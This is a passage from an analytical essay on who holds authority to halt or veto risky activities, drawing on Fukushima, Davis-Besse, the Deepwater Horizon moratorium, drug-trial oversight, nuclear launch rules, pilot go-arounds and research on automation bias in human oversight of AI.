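Besides permitting a halt, these provisions allow someone at the scene to set a safety rule aside. Regulators cannot foresee every emergency, and obeying a rule can occasionally make one worse. The procedures probably differ because of the time available. A captain may have only seconds to act, whereas automatic trips already handle the fastest reactor shutdowns, which leaves more time for a second person to check an unusual plan. In both cases the regulator reviews the decision afterwards, so the person in charge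 doesn't have to argue with an official during the emergency.

### Seawater at Fukushima

In March 2011, staff at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and at the head office of its operator, TEPCO, disagreed about who had that kind of authority. An earthquake and tsunami had cut off the cooling for the reactors, which had shut down but were still producing heat. The Japanese government inquiry's chapter *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS* describes two emergency response centres, one at the head office in Tokyo and one at the plant under its superintendent, Masao Yoshida.

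Around noon on March 12, Yoshida ordered preparations to pump seawater into the Unit 1 reactor, and TEPCO's president approved them. At 14:54, as fresh water ran out, Yoshida ordered the injection. An explosion at 15:36 damaged the hoses, according to TEPCO, and workers did not start pumping until that evening. TEPCO's liaison at the prime minister's office then reported that the prime minister had not yet agreed, and officials there were asking whether seawater might restart the nuclear reaction. TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance* records that headquarters, not the plant, decided to stop the injection.

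Yoshida did not comply. He quietly told the man in charge of the pumping to carry on whatever he heard next, then loudly ordered a stop so that headquarters would hear it over the video link. Headquarters had formal authority, meaning the right to decide, but Yoshida had real authority, meaning effective control of the decision, because headquarters could not see the pumps and had to rely on what he told it.

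The order would have halted a safety measure rather than a dangerous machine. Leaving a hot reactor without water was plainly risky, and the officials could have continued their discussion while the pumps ran. Yoshida's choice was better than the one he was told to make. But it is a poor arrangement that depends on a superintendent deceiving his superiors, since a more obedient superintendent would have stopped the water and a less competent one might have disobeyed a good order. An existing rule giving the superintendent the final decision on emergency cooling would have made the deception unnecessary.

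### When people at the scene should decide

Speed is the main reason to give the people nearest the danger authority to halt an operation. The Clapham Common passengers stopped their train within seconds, while the assistant who waited for permission lost more than two minutes. People at the scene may also know things, as Yoshida did, that central decision-makers do not learn in time.

But they may see only part of what is happening. The passengers at both London stations feared a fire, and neither train was on fire. Their fear was reasonable given the smoke and the locked doors, but their mistake shows why an alarm in a tunnel should alert the driver instead of applying the brakes. Other passengers pull alarms for no reason. Greater Anglia, a train company in eastern England, counted 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or almost 19 minutes each. Such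 stops are a nuisance for a railway, but they could be a serious danger at a plant where every abrupt stop carries a risk.

Evidence from workplaces suggests that workers stop work too rarely. In a 2010 RAD Group survey cited by the Chemical Safety Board, 2,600 workers, mostly in oil and gas services, directly intervened in only 39% of the unsafe acts they observed. They held back because they expected the other person to become angry or defensive, or doubted that they could stop the work. The figure probably overstates how often workers would shut down a plant, because asking a colleague to put on a harness is much easier than halting a refinery unit against a manager's wishes.

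A stop-work policy can also shift the blame for an accident onto the workers. After a fire killed four people at the Tosco refinery in Martinez, California, in 1999, management said the workers had the authority to stop the job and should have used it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board replied that such authority was desirable but less effective than good planning, because it depends on a worker contradicting a supervisor in the middle of a job, when idle contractors and equipment are already costing money.

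The board's remedy was to set the criteria for a shutdown in advance. Workers would then only have to recognise that a leak met the criteria, without weighing the risks under pressure or persuading their managers. After the fire, Chevron adopted a protocol for responding to leaks. A qualified operator still has to carry out the shutdown, and such a protocol will not cover hazards that nobody foresaw. For those hazards, the operator needs a general power to stop the unit, and other workers need a quick way to reach the operator.

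## Halts ordered by public officials and courts

The managers who could have shut down Chevron's crude unit in 2012 worked for the company that would have lost the production. Public officials have no such stake in keeping a plant running, and this is the usual argument for also giving the state the power to halt one. But closing a business is a drastic step for a government, and legislatures have granted powers that vary widely in strength.

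### From asking a court to having a duty

| Law | Who decides on the halt | Key words |
|---|---|---|
| US workplace safety statute | A court, if the Labor Secretary asks | "upon petition of the Secretary" |
| US Clean Air Act, section 303 | A court or, if a lawsuit would be too slow, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for up to 60 days | "may issue such orders as may be necessary" |
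| US nuclear rule, 10 CFR 2.202 | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | "immediately effective pending further order" |
| EU Seveso III Directive, Article 19 | National authorities, which have to act | "shall prohibit" |

The Labor Secretary has the weakest of these powers. Under the U.S. Code (2017), the Secretary must petition a federal district court to act against a workplace danger that could kill or seriously injure someone before ordinary enforcement removes it. An inspector who finds such a danger can't order a halt, but must warn the workers and the employer and tell them that he is recommending a petition. A temporary order issued without notice to the employer lasts at most five days. The court can exempt the people needed to stop a process in a "safe and orderly manner", so it can halt work without forcing an abrupt shutdown that could cause an accident.

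If the Secretary's failure to petition a court is arbitrary or capricious, an employee at risk can sue to compel the petition. Because that lawsuit would only start a second one, it is unlikely to help anyone facing an imminent danger, though the threat of a suit may encourage the Secretary to act.

The EPA started from much the same position. The 1970 text in George Washington University's *Legislative History and a Recounting of § 303 Uses* let the agency's head respond to a dangerous pollution source by suing. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, a 1977 amendment also let the agency issue orders directly, but these expired after 24 hours unless it sued, and Congress extended the limit to 60 days in 1990. The agency must still go to court first if a lawsuit would protect the public promptly. Before acting, it has to consult state and local authorities and try to confirm its information.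 If it sues before the 60 days run out, the order continues for another 14 days, or longer if the court agrees.

The NRC can suspend a plant's licence without going to court. Under eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*, the suspension can take effect at once if the NRC finds that public health or safety requires this or that a violation was wilful. The order must give reasons, but "potentially hazardous conditions" are enough, even without an alleged violation. The company can ask the presiding officer, who acts as the judge in the case, to lift the immediate effect by arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" and not on adequate evidence.

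The presiding officer may not suspend the order while considering this request. Even a ruling in the company's favour has no effect until the commissioners have dealt with it, so the reactor stays shut until then. NRC (2015) clarified that the company must first produce evidence that the order lacks adequate support, and the agency's staff must then persuade the presiding officer that the support is adequate.

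In Europe, the Seveso III Directive covers about 11,000 sites that hold dangerous substances. Article 19 requires member states to prohibit the use of a site, or part of one, if the operator's measures against major accidents are "seriously deficient". It allows them to do so if the operator has only failed to submit a required report on time. Operators can appeal in both cases.

A duty to close seriously deficient sites leaves officials less room to give way to a company, but they still have to judge which sites are seriously deficient. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) records that national authorities closed 67 sites (0.6% of the total) on this ground between 2019 and 2022. These sites were in only nine of the 27 member states. It seems unlikely that the other 18 had no seriously deficient sites in those four years,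 so national authorities probably interpret "seriously deficient" differently.

Authorities have worried about inconsistent interpretation. In *Survey on Enforcement*, Domján (2021) asked on behalf of Hungary's disaster-management directorate whether any member state had a detailed checklist to prevent it. *Seveso prohibition of use in Romania* sets out that country's written criteria, which include failing to submit documents on time, an optional ground under the directive. Romanian officials must also avoid "unjustified impairment" of the operator's business. This requirement is reasonable, but it gives officials back some of the discretion that the word "shall" removed.

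### The shutdown order for Davis-Besse

In 2001 the NRC nearly ordered Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, to shut down. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reconstructs what happened. Cracks had been found in another plant's nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC asked similar plants to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they were safe without an inspection. Inspecting required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when the plant would shut down for refuelling anyway.

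The NRC's request for plant inspections had no legal force. An NRC official said in Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) that it was not a regulatory requirement. Most plants complied anyway, and by late autumn only Davis-Besse and one other plant had not done the inspections.

The NRC's staff had good reason to suspect a leak. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably had them too. The plant's operating conditions allowed no leakage through the vessel. In mid-September the staff concluded that the plant met only one of the five safety principles they were using, and they later doubted that it met even that one.

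The NRC could order a shutdown for a clear violation that put the public at risk, but its officials believed they needed direct proof that this particular reactor was leaking. GAO called this a Catch-22, because getting that proof required shutting the plant down. The staff therefore drafted an order on the other ground, a potentially hazardous condition.

At the end of November, the NRC told FirstEnergy that the draft order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the agency not to issue it. The next day, FirstEnergy offered to shut down by February 16, lower the reactor's operating temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit (318 to 314 °C), and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle blew out. The NRC accepted within days and dropped the order.

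One NRC official described the measures as "window dressing", because such a small drop in temperature over seven weeks would hardly slow a crack. The staff thought the assigned operator would reduce the risk significantly, but after approving the delay they learned that the operator would also have other duties.

The plant shut down in February without an accident. On March 7, 2002, FirstEnergy found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor's lid. Boric acid in the leaking coolant had eaten through six inches (15 cm) of steel, leaving only a steel lining less than a third of an inch (8 mm) thick to hold back the reactor's cooling water. The lining had begun to bulge and crack. If it had given way and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

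An order in December would have spared the public seven weeks of operation with a badly weakened vessel, though it would not have prevented the cavity, which had been growing for years. The NRC's estimate of the risk during those weeks left out corrosion. The agency put the chance of a nozzle failure causing a serious loss of coolant at about 1 in 50 per year, and used FirstEnergy's figure of 1 in 370 for the chance that such an accident would damage the core. Together, these give a risk of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 per year. Under its guidance for licence changes, the NRC would generally refuse a change that added 1 in 100,000 or more to this risk, so even the flawed estimate was over five times the limit.

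NRC officials answered that the risk was temporary and that they had allowed much higher risks at other plants. But GAO found that the risk figure for the seven weeks alone was about ten times the limit in other NRC guidance for relaxing a plant's technical specifications.

Officials had the means to halt the reactor, since reactors shut down routinely for refuelling. They also had the authority, because a rule that accepts "potentially hazardous conditions" as a ground does not require proof of a leak, and cracks at all six sister reactors look like more than suspicion. Whether the officials lacked the will is harder to say. The NRC's Inspector General concluded in December 2002 that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the decision. The commissioners rejected that report as largely "unjustified, unfair, and misleading" (NRC, 2003). *Anatomy of a Flawed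 Decision*, subtitled "NRC Has a Brain, But No Spine" and issued by the anti-nuclear group NIRS, took the opposite view from the commissioners.

GAO could neither confirm nor refute the Inspector General's finding because the NRC had kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision. The NRC took a year to give FirstEnergy a written explanation, which was four pages long.

The NRC had no guidance on when to order a shutdown or how good the evidence had to be, so its staff borrowed the guidance for licence amendments. That guidance did not explain how to weigh the five principles or what to do if a plant failed some of them. Officials who might have been willing to act under a clear test first had to devise one while facing the company's objections. GAO recommended that the agency write specific guidance for shutdown decisions, but the NRC disagreed.

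Learning of the draft order led FirstEnergy to shut down six weeks earlier than it had planned. The threat of a halt can be useful, but the regulator must be prepared to carry it out if the company's offer is inadequate. The NRC asked for an offer before it had decided what would be adequate.

### The deepwater drilling moratorium

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. The US Department of the Interior then ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose vessels supply offshore rigs, sued, and in June a federal district judge blocked the moratorium. Perez recounts that the judge objected to a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" and to the assumption that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed.

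The department withdrew its order, which had covered drilling in more than 500 feet (150 metres) of water, and issued another based on the type of blowout equipment. The second order stopped largely the same rigs. The district court treated this as contempt and awarded more than $500,000 in legal fees. A federal appeals court reversed that decision because it read the injunction as forbidding only the first order, so the department could still impose another.

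No appeals court decided whether the original moratorium was too broad. The department had already replaced it, so the judges dismissed the appeal as moot.

In the first weeks after an accident, nobody can say which other rigs share its cause. The district judge was partly right, since the rigs had different owners, crews and equipment, and some may have been safe. But if regulators had to show that each rig was dangerous before stopping it, they would repeat the NRC's mistake of asking for proof that only a halt and an inspection could supply.

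A regulator can reasonably halt a whole class if it can identify a danger that the members probably share. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, nobody had yet established the cause of two crashes, but the aircraft all had the same flight-control software. Deepwater rigs had less in common. A better first order would have named the suspect equipment or practices and allowed any operator who could show that its rig was free of them to resume drilling. Every rig would still have stopped on the first day, but the safer ones could have restarted before six months had passed.

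The lost time mattered a great deal to the companies. Rigs left the Gulf, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The legal writer Amanda Hale, whom Perez cites, estimates that the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs and that deepwater permits fell by about 71%. The moratorium may account for only part of this damage, because its effects are difficult to separate from those of the oil spill and the slower permitting that followed.

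### Driverless cars in California

In California, a company needs a state permit to run cars with nobody at the wheel, and the state can stop the cars by suspending the permit, without going to court. In October 2023 the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The department considered the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board.

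A halt on driverless cars can also be narrower. Suppose a company's cars kept driving into construction closures on freeways but caused no trouble on city streets. An order could bar them only from freeways and leave the rest of the service running, which is roughly what the judge in the drilling case had wanted.

Suspending the whole fleet might do harm if the cars crashed less often than human drivers, because many passengers would end up in more dangerous vehicles. But a crash rate is an average, so a car can be safer than a human driver on most trips and still handle a closed freeway badly.

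Limiting a halt to certain roads would have been harder with Cruise. Its car dragged a pedestrian because of a fault in how it behaved after a collision, and a collision can happen on any street, so there was no obvious type of road to exclude. A regulator that suspects a company of withholding information also has less reason to trust its account of where the cars are safe.

A software update can sometimes carry out a halt without taking any vehicles off the road. When the federal safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas in December 2023 over their Autosteer feature, the recall was a software update that added warnings and restrictions, as Perez notes. But an order can be only as narrow as the technology allows. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic withdrew its model Claude Fable 5 from everyone because it could not separate out the foreign users covered by a US export-control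 order.

### The case for public authority

Davis-Besse supports both the argument for outside officials and the argument against them. For more than a decade, FirstEnergy had put off a modification that would have made the reactor lid easier to inspect, mainly because of the cost. During earlier shutdowns, workers had cleaned off only as much boric acid as the company's restart schedule gave them time for. A company with these habits should not decide alone whether to stop.

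The NRC could also draw on evidence from more than one plant. FirstEnergy believed its own reactor lid was safe and had found nothing there to change its mind. Most of the evidence of danger came from the six sister reactors, and a national regulator was well placed to combine it. Regulators have the same advantage with drilling rigs, aircraft and robotaxis, where an accident at one company may be a warning to the others.

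But the NRC's independence did not make it sceptical. It rated FirstEnergy a good performer during the years when the corrosion was probably spreading, so it carried out fewer inspections of the plant and asked fewer questions. Its resident inspectors knew of boric acid deposits on the lid but did not recognise what they might mean. If the Inspector General's finding was correct, the NRC's conduct was an example of what critics of regulators call capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The favourable rating suggests a less sinister problem, which is that officials who have dealt with a company for years without trouble tend to believe what it tells them.

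Officials who can order a halt may have little choice but to rely on the company, since much of their information comes from it. FirstEnergy supplied one of the two numbers in the NRC's risk estimate. The agency had formal authority over the shutdown, but FirstEnergy held some of the real authority because it supplied figures the agency used, as Yoshida's staff did at Fukushima when only they could see the pumps. Inspectors with their own access to the equipment would reduce this dependence if they were trained well enough to understand what they saw.

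Public officials are also slow. Perez observes that courts and agencies mostly order halts after an accident, and that they are least able to deal with a catastrophe that develops faster than they can act. The NRC took more than two months to get from its staff's first doubts to a draft order. That pace was tolerable for cracks in metal but would be useless against a runaway reaction. Public halts therefore best suit dangers that build up over weeks or that many sites share, and the people on site need their own authority to order a halt when a danger develops faster.

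### What courts can and cannot correct

A court can cancel a halt that an official had no power to order, or one that rests on poor reasons, as the judge did with the first drilling moratorium. This may also make officials more careful, because an agency that expects to defend its order before a judge has a reason to record its evidence, which the NRC failed to do at Davis-Besse.

Courts can do much less when an agency decides not to act. The NRC never issued its shutdown order, so FirstEnergy had nothing to challenge, and if neighbours of the plant had sued to force the order, a judge would have had hardly any record to examine. The workplace statute does let employees sue over a failure to act, but winning only makes the agency petition for an order, and a second judge must then be convinced of the danger.

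Cancelling an order doesn't undo its effects. The district court lifted the first moratorium within weeks, but it could not bring back rigs that had left the Gulf. A court also can't easily stop an agency from reissuing an order with different wording, and perhaps it shouldn't, because an agency that made a mistake in its first order may still be right about the danger.

Private companies can exploit the wording of an order in the same way. In its case with the games company Epic, Apple obeyed an injunction to let app makers link to outside payment pages, but it charged a commission on the resulting purchases and added a warning screen that discouraged users. The courts held Apple in contempt. The US Supreme Court has agreed to consider whether a company can be in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an injunction that does not mention what the company did. The drilling case raises a similar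 question.

Sometimes nobody outside a company can check whether it has complied with an order. An inspector can see whether a reactor is running, but can't tell from outside whether a company has deleted a model or hidden it. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, ordered the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The commission had to rely on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them. As Perez points out, a model can be copied quickly, and further training can make a copy hard to recognise.

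Section 303 of the Clean Air Act divides the work sensibly for dangers that an agency can verify. The official can act at once, before a judge has learned the case, but must persuade a court to extend the halt much beyond 60 days. The NRC's procedure gives more weight to safety because the plant stays shut until the agency's commissioners agree otherwise, which is easier to justify for a reactor than for a taxi service. Neither procedure helps if the official never signs the order, so an agency also needs a written trigger and a requirement to record its reasons when it decides against a halt.

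## Vetoes held by people and committees

At Davis-Besse, the NRC had to consider shutting down a running reactor against the wishes of a company that would lose money every day it was idle. Many oversight arrangements try to avoid this situation by requiring someone's consent before an activity starts. This works only if that person is able to refuse and sometimes does.

Suppose a hospital wants an ethics committee's approval, a safety adviser's opinion and a department head's signature before an experiment begins. If the committee refuses, the experiment cannot lawfully start, so the committee has a binding veto. If the adviser objects, the hospital can go ahead anyway. The department head may have the right to refuse, but if he gets two minutes per form and never sees the data, his signature changes nothing. The three look alike on a checklist, and a good way to tell them apart is to ask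 what happened the last time each of them said no.

### Three bodies in a drug trial

In many drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. This prevents bias, but it also means that doctors may not notice if the drug is killing their patients. Large trials therefore often have a data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who look at the unblinded results while the trial is running. Two other bodies can stop the trial but usually know less about it.

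| Body | What it can do | Can the sponsor go ahead anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Data monitoring committee | Normally recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial | Yes |
| Institutional review board, the ethics committee for research on people | Refuses a study, or later suspends or ends its approval (45 CFR 46.113) | No, at the institutions the board covers |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Imposes a clinical hold, which delays a planned trial or suspends a running one (21 CFR 312.42) | No |

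The review board and the FDA can each veto a study or halt one already under way. A board can suspend approval if researchers break its requirements or if the study is associated with unexpected serious harm to participants, and it must give its reasons. Hospital officials may reject a study that the board approved, but nobody at the hospital can overrule the board's refusal.

The FDA can put a trial on hold if, among other reasons, the trial exposes people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury. It normally tries to settle the matter with the sponsor first, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. The FDA can impose the hold by telephone, but it must send a written explanation within 30 days.

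A study cannot begin if a review board never reviews it, but if the FDA does not respond to an application to test a new drug, the sponsor may start testing 30 days after the agency received it. Anyone drafting a veto has to choose whether a lack of response blocks the activity or allows it. The choice matters most when the veto holder is busy, understaffed or under pressure to ignore problems.

The committee with the best information has the weakest formal power, usually because the sponsor is legally responsible for the trial and needs decisions to be made in one place. But a sponsor that ignored a recommendation to stop would have a lot to explain to the FDA and the review boards, so the committee often has real authority in practice.

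### The pause in AstraZeneca's vaccine trials

On September 6, 2020, AstraZeneca paused its COVID-19 vaccine trials around the world because a volunteer in Britain had developed unexplained neurological symptoms. Its American trial, planned for about 30,000 people, had started about a week before. An independent committee reviewed the safety data, and the British trial resumed on September 12 with the British regulator's agreement.

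Despite a favourable recommendation, the company could not restart in the United States the same week. The FDA kept the American trial on hold until October 23, almost six weeks longer, while it examined safety data from the trials in other countries. The review boards could also have suspended their approval, but the FDA's hold already prevented the trial from continuing.

It is hard to judge whether the extra six weeks were justified. The FDA eventually concluded that the trial could safely continue, which suggests that the British decision was reasonable too. But the agency did not know that in September, and the trial was giving the vaccine to healthy people.

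The monitoring board for the American trial of AstraZeneca's vaccine had influence without a veto. In March 2021 the company announced that the vaccine was 79% effective. The board told the company and the US government's infectious-disease institute that it was concerned the announcement used outdated data, and the institute made this public within a day. AstraZeneca soon published an updated figure of 76%. The board had no power to forbid a press release, but it had seen the data and could report its concern to someone outside the company.

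### Launch officers and the President

American nuclear weapons have some of the strictest consent rules. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch codes, and each of the two people present must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the underground centres that control the Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their launch switches together, at stations too far apart for one person to work both. Many weapons also have coded locks, called permissive action links, which the United States began to fit in the 1960s. Without the code, a thief or rogue officer cannot arm the weapon.

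All of this restrains the people who have custody of the weapons, but not the President, who has sole authority to order their use. The President may consult the defence secretary and the generals, but does not need their agreement or that of Congress. Officers check that an order really came from the President and then carry it out, whether or not they think it is a good idea.

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane President. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. The two-person rule is meant to stop a lone officer from launching without authorization, so it doesn't address the danger Hering raised. A launch officer can physically obstruct a launch by not turning a switch, but has no right to refuse a valid order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but a crew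 with a few minutes and no knowledge of the wider situation is badly placed to identify one.

The locks and the paired officers are therefore tools of control, and they do not determine who has the right to order a launch. Adding a third officer to each crew would make an unauthorised launch less likely but would not change the President's authority.

The main argument for sole authority is speed. A missile fired from Russia could reach the United States in about half an hour, and a President who had to find and persuade a second official might lose the chance to respond. This argument is serious for retaliation but much weaker for a first strike, when the President chooses the moment. Members of Congress have repeatedly introduced bills that would forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war, but none has become law. Such a bill would create a veto over the decision itself,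 which no lock on a warhead can do, but requiring more people to agree also raises the chance that one of them can't be reached.

### Pilots who land anyway

Launch crews would have to break the rules to refuse, whereas airline pilots are required to abandon a landing and go around if their approach is unstable, but seldom do. An approach is unstable if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or is descending too steeply when it reaches a set height. The figures in Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) imply that about 400 of every 10,000 approaches are unstable, and that crews make the required go-around in only about 12 of those 400, which is the 3% that Perez cites.

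*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports a survey of 2,340 pilots on why crews go around or land from an unstable approach. Pilots who had done both in the previous five years were randomly assigned to recall one or the other. On a six-point scale, those recalling a go-around rated the risk of the instability at 4.20 on average, and those recalling a landing rated it at 2.36. Across the whole sample, 56% of pilots who described a go-around remembered somebody prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13% of those who described a landing.

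Fear of punishment explains little of why pilots land from unstable approaches instead of going around. Only about one pilot in twenty said their company reprimanded crews for going around, while nearly half said it reprimanded them for landing from an unstable approach. Pilots who had landed from one tended to agree that they should not have. They also reported more pressure from colleagues to land than pilots who had gone around, and some felt inhibited by the authority structure in the cockpit.

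These are memories, and pilots who landed safely may remember the approach as less dangerous than it was. The go-arounds also involved more wind shear and poorer visibility, so some of the gap in perceived risk was probably justified. But the difference in prompting is large, and it suggests a cheap remedy, which is to make speaking up a routine part of the landing procedure. Where an airline can afford it, the report's preferred remedy is an automatic alert, because it doesn't depend on someone being willing to risk offending the captain.

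Some of the pilots' reluctance is sensible. Crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Blajev and Curtis think the existing criteria may require go-arounds from approaches that carry very little risk, and pilots did not find the criteria realistic. A veto holder who is told to refuse too often may stop taking the instruction seriously. But a couple of airlines said, off the record, that their compliance was close to 100%, so the 3% rate is not inevitable. Airline managers seemed less interested in the question than their pilots. Only 164 completed a parallel survey, out of 880 visits to its website.

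### Deferring to AI advice

People who check a machine's recommendations are also prone to automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The report describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI.

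Training does not stop people from following wrong advice from AI. In a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI diagnosed six written cases, with advice from ChatGPT-4o that they were free to ignore. For half of the physicians, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice had no planted errors, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

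Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

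Members of the public are no better at catching an AI's mistakes on reasoning problems. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people such problems with an AI assistant whose accuracy they secretly varied. Participants accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to a summary in Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*. In one experiment with 450 participants, half received a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that this raised the rejection rate for faulty advice from 20% to 42%. However, real overseers rarely get immediate feedback.

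A high rate of agreement does not by itself prove automation bias, because agreeing with a system that is nearly always right is sensible. A veto works only if people use it on the bad recommendations. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations, some fair and some biased. The professionals followed fair and biased advice at the same rate, 55%, so their frequent vetoes did not filter out discrimination. EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission group that reported the results, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent it. In an American experiment with 528 people screening job applicants, covered in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants' choices also mirrored the racial bias of the recommendations.

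In most of these experiments, errors were far more common than they would be in a system fit for use. Rarer errors may be harder to catch, since an overseer who has approved a thousand good recommendations has little reason to expect a bad one. The overseer may also lose the skill needed to recognise it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes this as "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that automation leaves people least prepared for the rare events in which human judgement matters most.

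A warning can help if it appears in the right place. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested one on 72 physicians with AI training. All of them received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong in three of six cases. Half also saw the system's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the trial shows that such warnings can work but leaves the size of the benefit uncertain.

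### Responsibility without control

Governments have nevertheless relied heavily on human overseers. Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, some stress that officials must keep their discretion, and others call for "meaningful" human input.

The word "solely" makes the first group easy to satisfy. An agency can put a clerk at the end of the process, and the decision is no longer solely automated, even if the clerk approves everything. Policies that stress discretion at least give the clerk a right to refuse, but the experiments suggest this is not enough. The later EU AI Act addresses this problem to some extent by naming automation bias in Article 14.

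Green argues that such policies do harm as well as failing to help, because they reassure the public about flawed algorithms and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility, which then falls on whoever was operating the system. Green's examples include a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police relied on a false face-recognition match and the officers who used it could be blamed. Those officers may well have investigated badly, but they did not choose the software. A department also makes a mistake when it buys a tool knowing that people tend to believe its results.

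The attorney Arthur Sidney similarly argues in FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* that a reviewer may satisfy a legal requirement while lacking the information, expertise, time or support to challenge the system. Somebody else, he argues, must have the power to suspend the system and must answer for the result. The fair rule would hold reviewers responsible only for errors they had a realistic chance of catching.

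Green would move the veto to an earlier stage. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval. This would replace thousands of vetoes over individual decisions, each held by a hurried clerk, with one veto over adoption. The earlier stage seems a better place for the veto, but an algorithm that passes review can still go wrong, and people affected by a decision will still need someone who can change it.

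### A veto over military uses of AI research

Sahoo and colleagues also want an early veto, at the points where research passes to a military user. Their March 2026 proposal lists these points as grants, licences, deployment contracts and the release of models or code. When a university receives defence money, for example, its administrators would have ten days to write a memo on the risks, and a committee would have 30 days to decide. The grounds for refusal would be set in advance, such as use in autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Researchers could appeal, and the committee would reconsider each veto every year.

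The argument rests partly on a small numerical model, in which the veto's success is largely built into the equations. Without a veto, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is αⁿ⁻¹/n, where n is the number of actors in the chain and α is the chance that each coordinates with the next. With the default values of six actors and α = 0.95, this share is about 0.13. Competition for funding limits voluntary restraint to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model multiplies these two numbers by the amount of ethics review, so even the maximum amount reduces harm only from 100 to about 98.

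For a veto, the model sets the enforceable share to 1 and restraint to whatever level of enforcement the modeller enters. Harm is then 100 × (1 − enforcement), so an enforcement level of 0.8 gives a harm of 20. A level of 0.03, which represents a veto used about as reliably as pilots use the go-around, gives 97, hardly better than no veto. The model is a fair illustration of how responsibility gets lost in a long chain, but it cannot show that a veto would work, because that result depends on the enforcement level the modeller chooses.

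The historical examples also give limited support. Sahoo and colleagues describe the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, as having veto power, yet they acknowledge that it cannot impose sanctions and must refer violations to the UN Security Council. Such a referral is closer to a monitoring committee's recommendation than to a veto. Ethics review boards are a better precedent because their refusals are binding. Sahoo and colleagues state that federal rules protect boards and researchers from retaliation, but they do not name a provision, and they acknowledge that institutional culture can still undermine a board.

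The committee's membership is harder to settle. The paper argues that the communities most exposed to military AI should control the process and be able to block projects, not just comment on them. But its model charter for a university sets up a committee of eight members with equal votes: three researchers, two ethicists or policy experts, two community representatives and a lawyer. A veto needs five votes, so the community representatives could start a case but would need the support of three of the other six members to block a project. Giving them a majority would fix this, but it would strengthen another objection that the authors take seriously, which is that nobody elected these people to decide what a university may research.

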